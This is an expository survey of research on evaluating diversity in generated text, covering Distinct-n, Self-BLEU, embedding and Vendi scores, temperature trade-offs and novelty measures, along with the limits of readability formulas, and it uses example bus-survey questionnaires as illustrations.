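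| Score | Spearman correlation with human diversity ratings |
|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.02 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.13 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU-2 | −0.15 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU-4 | −0.08 |
| Recall, using BLEU-2 | 0.21 |
| Recall, using word vectors | 0.21 |

Gupta and colleagues mention in a footnote that they subtracted Self-BLEU from 1, so the expected correlation with diversity is positive rather than negative. The −0.15 therefore has the wrong sign, meaning that groups with less shared wording got slightly lower diversity ratings.

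The rating procedure probably explains part of this. The workers had just picked out the suitable replies, and the team wanted ratings of replies that were both varied and appropriate. One of the systems retrieved old replies from its training data instead of writing new ones, and in a separate test people rated its replies as poor. Five retrieved replies may share few words and still not fit the conversation.

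The same procedure favours recall, because the references are suitable replies. Even so, 0.21 is a weak correlation. The workers agreed only moderately with one another (kappa = 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but noise alone is unlikely to explain a significant result in the wrong direction.

### Sets written to be varied or repetitive

Ratings like these mix several things together. Tevet and Berant (2020) avoided this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* by producing sets of texts whose diversity they controlled and checking whether each score changed with that diversity. The tasks were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words.

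In their decoding test, the researchers had language models write texts at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, with ten texts per set. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. For a story about a fire next door, most of the endings at a temperature of 0.25 were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

In the content test, a crowdworker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then chose one and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning but changing the words. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull." Both sets have form diversity, but only the varied one has much content diversity.

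Other crowdworkers then rated how diverse each set was, with ten ratings per set. These ratings are not the standard of comparison here. They are being tested in the same way as Distinct-n, against the temperature or the instructions to the writers:

| Test and score | Story endings | Reddit replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature: human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
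| Content: Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content: human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

These are Spearman correlations, and Distinct-n is averaged over n = 1 to 5. The correlations for the content test understate how well the scores separate varied sets from repetitive ones. Half of the sets are of each kind, so a score with few ties can reach a correlation of only about 0.87 even if it separates them perfectly. The human ratings of story endings, at 0.85, are almost at that limit. With the best possible cut-off, they classify 95% of those sets correctly, compared with 77% for Distinct-n.

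Distinct-n can do well on the temperature test and badly on the content test because temperature mostly changes the words. A higher temperature produces rarer words and fewer repeated phrases, both of which raise Distinct-n. In the content test, the writers varied their words in both kinds of set, so counting different words is much less useful for telling the sets apart. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly affects form, which is consistent with people's ratings tracking temperature less closely than Distinct-n did. A study that raises the temperature and reports a higher Distinct-n has therefore shown little about whether the model's content is more diverse.

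Distinct-n still captures some content diversity because, as Tevet and Berant observe, it is almost impossible to vary what a set of texts says without also varying the words. The content test used only 200 sets per task. On McDiv, a larger dataset they collected with about 2,000 sets per task, Distinct-n had correlations of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.48 and could classify about three quarters of the sets correctly.

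### Comparing meanings instead of words

The main alternative to counting words is to compare sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a trained model computes from a sentence. The training is meant to give sentences with similar meanings similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists a and b when one treats them as arrows:

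cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sentence embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A set's diversity score is the negative of the average similarity over all pairs of its sentences. "Do you agree that fares are unfairly high?" and "Would you say tickets cost too much?" share only the word "you", but their embeddings should be fairly close.

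Tevet and Berant used embeddings from the Sentence-BERT model and got correlations of 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68 in the content test. These were much higher than Distinct-n's correlations in all three tasks and lower than people's, though only slightly for Reddit replies.

Some of that success could still come from wording, since varied sets tend to use more varied words. The researchers therefore built a subset of McDiv, called McDiv nuggets, in which Distinct-n can't distinguish varied sets from repetitive ones. They sorted the sets by Distinct-n, split them into groups of 40 with similar scores, and drew equal numbers of varied and repetitive sets from each group. In a sample of 200 nuggets sets per task, Sentence-BERT still had correlations of 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75, compared with 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84 for human ratings. So both human ratings and embedding scores reflect differences in content that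 remain after the sets are balanced on Distinct-n. The near-zero correlation of Distinct-n on the nuggets isn't evidence against it, because the researchers chose the sets to produce that result.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) later found a flaw in the dataset. The story endings people chose to rephrase tended to be unusually specific or dramatic, such as "they quit", so the repetitive sets differ from the varied ones in more than their diversity. This matters most for scores based on how predictable a text is, such as the one the paper proposes, and probably less for Distinct-n.

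Khoriaty and colleagues' new score measures how hard each text is for a language model to predict when it has been given the others, with a penalty for incoherent text. At best, it classified 84.6% of the McDiv sets for a task correctly, while Sentence-BERT, an older embedding method, classified 89.7% correctly on the same task. The new score did worse than Sentence-BERT in all nine comparisons, even though Khoriaty and colleagues settled on its formula after seeing results on this benchmark, which would tend to raise its accuracy there.

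### Counting different meanings with the Vendi Score

An average of pairwise similarities doesn't say how many different things a set contains. The Vendi Score estimates this. One puts the similarities of all n sentences in an n × n table, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues, n numbers that add up to 1 and show how the variation is spread over independent directions. If these are λ₁ to λₙ, then:

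Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two sentences with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated sentences (s = 0) score 2, two identical ones (s = 1) score 1, and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1.22. A set of four sentences made up of two unrelated sentences and an exact copy of each also scores 2.

Some versions of the Vendi Score have a setting called the order. The formula above has order 1, while order 0.5 gives more weight to rare items. The table can also hold n-gram overlaps instead of embedding similarities, which makes the Vendi Score a measure of wording. A paper that reports a Vendi Score therefore needs to specify which similarity it used.

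### Paraphrased and scrambled sentences

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) is the largest comparison of the two families. It uses CommonGen, a task where a model writes everyday sentences containing a few given words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch". Three LLMs each wrote four sentences for every list of words.

The team then made less diverse versions by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others. If the original set is A, B, C and D, one version keeps A and B and adds a paraphrase of each. Another has A, two paraphrases of A, and B. They also made three kinds of damaged set. The first contains grammatical nonsense, such as a sentence about a frisbee throwing the dog at the stars. For the second, they shuffled the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, and for the third, they shuffled all the words, as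 in "catches I dog frisbee it throw the the after."

GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The team averaged five ratings per set and dropped pairs of sets whose averages differed by less than 0.5. They never compared a good set with a damaged one. The table shows how often each score agreed with GPT-4o on which set was more diverse, for sentences originally generated by GPT-4-turbo. Guessing would give 50%.

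| Score | All pairs | Good sentences | Damaged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Average embedding distance | 76.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi Score (embeddings, order 0.5) | 80.7% | 80.2% | 81.1% |

Across all pairs, Self-BLEU does no better than chance, and the best embedding scores reach about 81%. But on good sentences, Self-BLEU matches GPT-4o slightly more often than average embedding distance does, and the Vendi Score leads Self-BLEU by only about seven points. With the other two LLMs, that lead is four and ten points. Modern LLMs rarely scramble their words, so the results on good sentences (middle column) are more relevant to a generated questionnaire. Distinct-4 does worst on these, at 56–62% across the three models.

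Self-BLEU can clearly misjudge diversity even in fluent text. Zhang and colleagues compare two sets of four sentences about a couple walking their dog in the park. One set describes somewhat different situations, including one where the couple leave the dog at home. The other is roughly two sentences and a paraphrase of each. Self-BLEU-3, subtracted from 1 so that higher means more diverse, is 0.486 for the varied set and 0.593 for the paraphrases, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The Vendi Score ranks them correctly, with 2.69 for the varied set and 1.92 for the paraphrases, which is close to the number of distinct meanings in the paraphrase set, two.

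The advantage of embeddings also depends on the task. In ComVE, a model has to explain why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense. On this task, Self-BLEU-3 and the best Vendi Score agreed with GPT-4o almost equally often, on 77.3% and 77.4% of pairs, while Distinct-4 agreed on 73.8%. On a third task, DimonGen, where a model describes relationships between two concepts, embeddings led again, with 67.8% agreement compared with 62.2% for the best word-based scores.

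One of the published ComVE examples suggests a reason for the tie. All three sentences in its repetitive set say that driving a car to space is "not currently possible" or "currently not technologically possible". An n-gram score can detect this kind of repetition because the wording is nearly the same. The CommonGen paraphrases are designed to repeat ideas in different words, so they are a harder test than much ordinary output. A questionnaire generator could repeat itself in either way, and Set B's two fares questions repeat an idea in different words.

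### Does nonsense count as diverse?

The average scores show what happens to damaged text. All of these are on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher values meaning more diversity:

| Set | 1 − Self-BLEU-3 | Distinct-4 | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 |
| Two sentences and a paraphrase of each | 64.2 | 90.9 | 20.0 |
| Nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 |
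| Shuffled nouns and pronouns | 89.1 | 98.1 | 28.8 |
| Shuffled words | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 |

Shuffling words breaks up shared phrases, so Self-BLEU measures much less repetition even though the sentences contain the same words. Embedding distance rises only slightly after shuffling but a lot for nonsense. The Vendi Score (order 0.5) also rises slightly after shuffling, from 2.67 to 2.72. Embedding-based scores are therefore less affected by shuffling than n-gram scores, but nonsense can still raise them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't evaluate diversity without also considering quality.

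Some results for damaged text are hard to reconcile. Self-BLEU and Distinct-4 put the three kinds of damage in the same order on average, with fully shuffled sets highest and nonsense lowest, yet one has an accuracy of 27.6% on damaged text and the other 65.9%. When the team damaged ComVE sentences in the same three ways, the accuracy of every score fell below 50%, including the embedding scores, at 38–39%. The CommonGen figures alone are therefore not enough to conclude that embeddings are reliable on damaged text.

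Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that varied sentences should enrich the theme "without compromising realism and commonsense". A score that counts only differences will therefore disagree with GPT-4o about nonsense, partly because it uses a different definition of diversity. Whether 27.6% is a failure of Self-BLEU depends on whether you think diversity should include making sense.

People seem to let quality affect their ratings of diversity. In a pilot study by Tevet and Berant, graduate students gave low diversity ratings to sets of varied but poor texts. In their main study, Tevet and Berant asked workers to rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. People also had trouble judging more than ten responses at once. Rating the similarity of every pair instead cost about three times as much, and those ratings correlated less strongly with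 temperature than ratings of the whole set did (0.74 against 0.81).

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar result. Three people rated sets of five stories from each of three training methods, using 30 prompts. One method's relative diversity was lower in the human ratings than on the study's automatic diversity measure, possibly because its stories were poor. That measure still matched the human ranking of the methods better than average cosine distance did. A ranking of only three methods is weak evidence about cosine distance, but the possible effect of story quality is another reason to collect separate ratings of quality and diversity.

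### How good are the labels?

In the CommonGen comparison, Zhang and colleagues asked five linguistically trained people to choose the more diverse set of sentences in just 70 pairs. GPT-4o agreed with them 80.6% of the time on average, and the five people agreed only moderately with one another (kappa = 0.45). All 70 pairs contained good sentences, so people did not check the labels for damaged text.

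On good sentences, the Vendi Score agreed with GPT-4o 80.2% of the time and Self-BLEU 73.5%. If their errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's, they would agree with a person only about 68% and 64% of the time. The true figures could be higher or lower, since either score might share GPT-4o's errors or make different ones, so the seven-point gap between them may not hold for agreement with people.

GPT-4o was also strongly biased towards whichever set came second. When the team asked it to choose the more diverse set, it picked the second in 87% of pairs, even though they had randomly swapped the order. The team therefore asked it to rate each set from 1 to 5 instead. Both sets still appeared in the same prompt, so order may still have affected the ratings, and averaging five ratings would not remove that effect if the order stayed the same.

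Other checks on LLM labels are small or less reassuring than described. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compares people with an LLM judge on 18 prompts. Both usually preferred the same system, but the 18 pairs of scores in the paper have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.4, though it describes the results as highly correlated. This is enough agreement to conclude which system is more diverse on average, but not to trust the judge on each prompt.

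In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had five newer LLMs rate the diversity of 95 sets of ten responses. The LLMs agreed less about diversity (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) than about quality (0.59) or novelty (0.65). Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the team's main experiments, agreed only weakly with the others on diversity and scored it 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale. The team warns that agreement between LLMs can't replace checks against human judgments.

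### Agreement on averages and on single sets

Chen and colleagues used that judge to compare the different kinds of score on 5,809 sets of ten responses to creative tasks and maths problems. Their n-gram score is the proportion of each response's words that lie outside any run of words it shares with the other nine, averaged over run lengths of 5 to 12 words. Like Distinct-n and Self-BLEU, it measures shared wording.

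| Comparison | Single sets | Averages for 60 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and embedding distance | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LLM judge and n-gram score | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Embedding distance and n-gram score | 0.65 | 0.67 |

A condition is one combination of model, dataset and generation method. Scores based on embeddings again agree with the judge more than scores based on shared wording do, and agreement is better on condition averages than on single sets. The averages were very stable when the team computed them from random halves of the prompts. The team takes this as a sign that noise can't explain the moderate correlations. That holds for the averages, but a judge's rating of any single set could still be noisy. The study has no human ratings, so it shows which automatic methods agree with one another but not which are right.

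*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found a similar ranking when it compared diversity scores with human judgments. Across all tasks, the Spearman correlation with the raters' majority view was 0.80 for embedding diversity, 0.64 for vocabulary diversity and 0.26 for a score based on compression. These results are much better than those for chatbot replies in 2019. But the correlations varied widely by task type, from 0.43 to 0.82 for embeddings and from 0.25 to 0.70 for vocabulary. Compression did better within most task types than across all tasks, perhaps because responses to different tasks differ in length.

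Embedding-based scores could still treat useful consistency in a questionnaire as repetition. A general-purpose embedding model may well place the three questions in Set A close together because their wording is so similar. None of these studies tests that case.

On short texts, word-based scores also have little room to rise when diversity improves. Chen and colleagues found that their n-gram score came close to its maximum once the judge's diversity rating reached 2 or 3 out of 5, whereas embedding distance kept rising until the rating reached 5. Set B already has the best possible Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU-4. If the bus company replaces "Would you say tickets cost too much?" with "Would you say drivers are polite enough?", the questionnaire covers a new subject, but neither score changes. Distinct-1 falls from 0.95 to 0.91 because "are" now appears twice.

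## Is more diverse text better text?

Some researchers treat diversity as a sign of quality because weak generators repeat themselves, as early chatbots and GANs did. They reason that a system that repeats itself less should be better.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences that ranged from very probable to very improbable under a language model. Sentences in the middle of this range got the best ratings. The most probable sentences got surprisingly low ratings, and such text often just repeats the prompt. The least probable sentences also did badly, because such text tends to be nonsense. A diversity score penalises repetitive text, but it also rewards nonsense.

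So repetition can show that text is bad, but some bad text isn't repetitive. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that a model producing random words gets a perfect Self-BLEU score. Here is a third bus questionnaire: "Turnip the below fares?", "Green satisfied rather anvil?" and "Seven of drivers whistle?" Its Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 are both 1.00 and its Self-BLEU-4 is 0. It scores better than Set A on all three metrics and better than Set B on one, and it ties with Set B on the other two.

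Developers can also apply a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested such penalties using MTLD, which measures how long a text can run before its type-token ratio drops below a set level. Even a mild penalty raised MTLD to more than four times the level of human writing, and stronger penalties often produced nonsense. Human writing scores far below the maximum, so a higher MTLD doesn't necessarily mean better text.

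### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the most common way to make a model's output more varied. If a model gives each possible next word a probability p, a temperature of T changes it to:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

Suppose the model gives "fares" a probability of 0.8 and "turnips" 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of "turnips" to 0.06, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 0.33. Neither setting changes what the model has learned about buses.

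*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compares samples from a model trained on news at different temperatures. At a temperature of 0, the model wrote the same sentence about a company's shares every time. At 0.7, the sentences were good and reasonably varied. At 1.0, they were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 2.0 the grammar broke down, as in "Front wants zero house blood number places".

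Newer models can be sampled at higher temperatures without losing much quality, but only up to a point. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) varied the temperature of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 from 0 to 2 on translation and summarization. Diversity, measured as 1 minus Self-BLEU, generally rose across the whole range, while quality stayed fairly stable up to 1.0 and then fell sharply. Some extra variety may therefore reduce quality very little, but the diversity score alone can't be used to tell when quality starts to fall.

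Raising the temperature to make text more diverse can also make it much worse. On multiple-choice questions requiring common sense, *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) found that every method it tested already had a diversity score above 93% at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures barely raised diversity but made the answers significantly less accurate. In *p-less Sampling* (2025), which used a different question set, the diversity scores of two methods rose from 0.63 at a temperature of 1.0 to 0.98 and 1.00 at 2.0, but their reasoning got worse.

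The same conflict appeared in people's ratings when *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019) compared several ways of getting varied replies from a dialogue model. The more diverse methods tended to get lower ratings for quality.

### The quality-diversity curve

Temperature affects both quality and diversity, so comparing two systems at a single temperature can mislead. Suppose generator X scores 60 for quality and 40 for diversity, while generator Y scores 50 for quality and 60 for diversity. These scores don't show which generator has higher quality at the same level of diversity. If lowering Y's temperature until its diversity is also 40 raises its quality to 70, Y is better at that level, but if its quality rises only to 55, X is better.

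Training can make one model's choices more predictable than another's, so setting both to a temperature of 1 doesn't make a comparison fair. Caccia and colleagues therefore generate text from each system at many temperatures and plot quality against diversity. A system is better if it has higher quality at every level of diversity, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the task needs.

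They used this method to check claims that GANs wrote better text than ordinary language models. One popular test used an artificial language for which researchers could calculate quality exactly, and lower scores were better. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, and the best GAN-style system scored 6.91. But just lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. A quality score alone can still mislead as badly as a diversity score alone, because the ordinary model got the best score of all, 4.58, at a temperature of 0.001, where a model writes a single sentence over and over.

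The study also gives results for real news and for text generated after training on it. BLEU-5 here measures overlap with real news, so a higher score is supposed to be better. A lower Self-BLEU-5 means more diversity.

| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
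| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |

TextGAN's Self-BLEU score clearly shows that it had collapsed into writing nearly the same thing repeatedly. But the three most diverse generators have the three lowest BLEU scores. MaliGAN's text is almost exactly as diverse as real news but much less like it. The ordinary language model beats LeakGAN on both BLEU and Self-BLEU, and across the full range of temperatures it had a better trade-off between the two scores than all the GANs tested.

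The curve is reliable only if the measures on its axes are. Caccia and colleagues found a temperature at which the ordinary model matched real news on BLEU, but it still produced sentences such as "it's no more than the amount of money we have of the decades". To get consistently good samples, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice as high as for real news. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later used the same procedure on a newer GAN. The GAN did slightly better than an ordinary model on a measure based on embeddings, but the ordinary model appeared more diverse on another pair of measures.

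### Counting only the good outputs

Another approach is to ignore variety among bad outputs. *Control the Temperature* (2025) has a model answer each question 25 times and measures diversity only among the correct answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds quality into the diversity score and calls the result effective semantic diversity.

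A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference tuning trains it towards answers that people prefer or a scoring model rates highly. Many researchers have concluded that preference tuning harms diversity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports, for instance, that a base version of Llama-3 produced 3.15 times as many distinct meanings as the tuned version, while the tuned version's quality score was 5.95 times as high. Those two figures don't show which model gives a user more usable ideas.

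Shypula and colleagues first tested this with 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each described a kind of input and let the model choose what the program should do with it. Every model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on all the test inputs without errors and returned something each time. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave identical outputs on every test. The score is:

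effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among valid programs / number of programs generated

If 20 of the 32 programs run and they do eight different things between them, the score is 8/32, or 0.25. Renaming variables or rewriting a loop doesn't raise it, and neither does code that crashes.

The second test used 100 creative writing prompts. Stories don't have outputs to compare, so GPT-4.1 mini rated each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories, all on scales from 0 to 1. A pair's score is:

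quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

Two good stories (quality 0.9 each) with a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32, while two nearly incoherent ones (quality 0.2 each) with a similarity of 0.1 score 0.04. The score weights stories by quality instead of applying a pass mark.

Preference-tuned models wrote programs with less varied wording and code structure than models with only supervised fine-tuning did. The differences were 0.83 and 1.30 standard deviations, both large by the usual convention. But the preference-tuned models' effective semantic diversity was 0.77 standard deviations higher because many more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, theirs duplicated each other's meaning more often.

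The results for stories look different. The table averages the study's listed scores, out of 100, over four model families and three prompt styles. DPO is a common preference-tuning method. The wording score is the length-adjusted version of Distinct-n, using four-word sequences.

| Diversity of stories | Base | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Content, ignoring quality | 72.9 | 58.6 | 41.6 |
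| Content, weighted by quality | 9.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

Base models look by far the most diverse of the three groups when quality is ignored, but they rank last when it is taken into account. The wording score is nearly the same for all three. Across all the systems tested, it ranged only from 96 to 99.5, while judged quality ranged from 17 to 92. The system with the highest wording score had the lowest quality.

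Shypula and colleagues also report that preference tuning gave a large gain over supervised fine-tuning on stories. The averages above don't show a large gain for DPO, so the evidence that preference tuning helps is stronger for programs. The story results also depend on a single LLM to judge both quality and similarity. The program checks are objective, but running without an error is a weak test of quality.

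Applying the same idea reverses the ranking of the two bus questionnaires. All three questions in Set A are sound and ask about different things, so it scores 3/3. Set B scores 1/3 because its leading question and double-barreled question fail. The difference in scores comes entirely from someone's judgment of which questions were sound.

### New phrases and creative ones

Some researchers measure creativity with n-gram novelty, which compares a text with the model's training data. Distinct-n instead measures how little a set of texts repeats itself. If a model copies a paragraph from a famous novel, the paragraph may have a high Distinct-n but almost no novelty. Novelty is high and Distinct-n is low when the model invents a strange sentence and repeats it ten times.

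Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether novelty of this kind matches what expert writers find creative. They took 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write passages from summaries of them. The models' training data is public and contains 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), respectively. To score a phrase's novelty, the researchers found, for each word, the longest run of preceding words that occurs in that data, and calculated how often the word follows it. A phrase scores higher when its words rarely follow those runs.

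Twenty-six professional writers then judged whether phrases made sense on their own, made sense in context, and seemed original. A phrase counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. Saakyan and colleagues report 7,542 judgments in their ICLR 2026 abstract and 8,618 in the full paper.

The odds that a writer judged a phrase creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in its novelty score. But in about 91% of judgments on phrases in the top quarter for novelty, the writer did not find the phrase creative. This is partly because the writers marked only 7% of all phrases as original, so most phrases would not be judged creative at any level of novelty. Still, someone who used the score to pick out creative phrases would mostly pick ordinary or clumsy ones. They would also miss some good ones, since a quarter of the creative phrases, including "That's the bottom of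 the heart, where blood gathers," had below-average novelty.

In the two open models' writing, phrases that scored as more novel were less likely to make sense in context, but human writing showed no such relationship. A smaller follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found the same tendency as in the open models, but it was not statistically significant. The writers judged that one of GPT-5's highly novel phrases, "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", did not fit its context.

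As with Shypula's team, one response is to combine the score with quality. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, use the harmonic mean of the share of n-grams absent from the training data, O, and an LLM judge's quality score, Q:

novelty = 2 × O × Q / (O + Q)

A score that combines the share of new n-grams with quality is close to zero if either part is. Raising the temperature of OLMo-7B kept increasing the share of new n-grams, but the combined score rose and then fell as quality dropped. The best temperature varied by task.

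### When less repetition is good news

The trade-off doesn't hold for every pair of systems. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B had both higher quality and more new n-grams than the base version on all three of their tasks. Inferring quality from diversity will therefore sometimes give the right answer, but a higher temperature can raise the same diversity scores while making the text worse.

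Diversity scores are more informative when researchers have already established quality by other means. If two systems write equally good stories, the less repetitive one is usually more useful to someone who wants ideas. Researchers can also compare quality at equal diversity. Zhang and Duckworth's team did this for three common ways of choosing words, using human ratings. The methods performed about equally at high diversity, but nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered more than diversity. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* found no significant difference between the same three methods.

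The value of variety depends on the task. Zhang and Duckworth's team express this as quality + λ × diversity, where λ is the value someone places on variety. λ might be large for a chatbot and zero for a translation. When it is zero, a higher diversity score is no reason to prefer one system over another, even if their quality is equal.

The scores also detect collapse well, as with TextGAN. If a generator writes "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?" three times, Self-BLEU is 1.00 and Distinct-1 is 0.33. For Set A, they are 0.84 and 0.42. Someone checking a large batch of questionnaires could use either score to choose which to read first, but would have to read them to tell useless duplicates from consistent wording that makes answers easier to compare.

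## What do readability formulas measure in a short text?

Readability formulas can score a single question, whereas diversity scores need several texts. This makes the formulas appealing for checking questionnaires, because a question that people can't understand is a bad one even if it suits the survey.

The two most common formulas use the same two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word:

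Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Rudolf Flesch published the Reading Ease formula in 1948. His book *How to Write Plain English* describes a scale from 0 (practically unreadable) to 100 (extremely easy), with 60 as the minimum for plain English. Comics averaged 92. A higher Flesch-Kincaid grade, by contrast, means harder text. The grade corresponds, in theory, to a US school grade, so an eighth-grader should understand a text with a grade of 8.

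The two formulas can disagree because they weight average sentence length and average syllables per word differently. An extra 0.1 syllables per word lowers Reading Ease as much as eight extra words per sentence, but raises the grade only as much as three extra words per sentence.

Four other common formulas also give a school grade:

| Formula | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Gunning Fog | 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables) |
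| SMOG | 3 + √(number of words with three or more syllables in 30 sentences) |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.1579 × percentage of words missing from a list of common words + 0.0496 × words per sentence + 3.6365 |

The SMOG formula here is the simple version described by IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers. Of the six formulas, only Dale-Chall uses a vocabulary list, which has about 3,000 words.

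All of the formulas ignore word order within a sentence. "Fares bus the with you are satisfied how?" gets the same scores as the original question in Set A. According to *Human factors and behavioral science*, a Bell Labs study of technical documents, the formulas predict difficulty that comes from a document's style, but not from its content, organization or format.

### The readers behind the formulas

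*Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces the history of the two Flesch formulas. Flesch based the first, from 1943, on standard reading tests for American children in grades 3 to 7. The tests had 376 passages with eight questions each, and Flesch looked for features of a passage that predicted the grade of children who answered at least 75% of its questions correctly. Five years later, he used the same tests to develop Reading Ease, which counts syllables instead of affixes and references to people.

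Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) worked out new weights for the US Navy to produce the grade formula, published in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. They tested 531 people at four technical training schools on 18 passages from Navy training manuals. If we accept a grade of 8 for a customer survey, we therefore assume that what made manuals hard for sailors in the 1970s also makes survey questions hard for bus passengers.

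The formulas are also meant for longer texts. *Are Readability Formulas Valid Tools for Assessing Survey Question Difficulty?* (Lenzner, 2014) gives the usual minimum as 100 words, and SMOG needs 30 sentences. Set A has 24 words and Set B has 22, each in three sentences.

### Scoring the bus questionnaires

Ignoring those minimums, as many users do, gives these results:

| Formula | Set A | Set B |
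|---|---|---|
| Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Coleman-Liau grade | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Gunning Fog grade | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| SMOG grade, scaled up to 30 sentences | 8.5 | 6.2 |

The flawed questionnaire scores as easier on all five formulas because Set A uses the word "satisfied" three times. Replacing "satisfied" with "happy" raises Set A's Reading Ease to 100.0 and makes Set A the easier set. Set A's grades range from 2.8 to 8.5, so its estimated reader is an eight-year-old or a teenager, depending on the formula.

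A question's Reading Ease score can also improve while a fault remains. "Do you agree that fares are unfairly high?" scores 82.4 on its own. Replacing "unfairly" with "much too" raises the score to 103.7, but the question is still leading.

Readability scores for single questions are very unstable. "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?" has ten syllables in eight words and a Reading Ease of 93.0. Replacing "fares" (one syllable) with "affordability" (six) lowers this to 40.1 and raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 2.3 to 9.7. The new question is clumsier, but it is hardly seven school years harder to read. Each extra syllable lowers Reading Ease by 10.6 points in an eight-word question but by only 0.8 in a 100-word text, where the same replacement would lower the score by about four points instead of 53.

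Syllable counts are also a poor guide to which words people know. Lenzner points out that many long English words, such as "unemployment", are easy to understand from their parts, while "dearth" is short but less familiar. "Affordability" is another long word that is easy to understand from its parts. Psychologists have found that extra syllables slow readers down mainly on rare or invented words, because readers recognise familiar words as wholes.

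Dale-Chall uses a vocabulary list instead of counting syllables, but the list can misclassify words. Lenzner notes that the 1995 version includes "maypole" and "washtub" but not "Internet" or "download". It also includes "satisfactory" but not "satisfied", so Dale-Chall counts one of the most common words in customer surveys as difficult.

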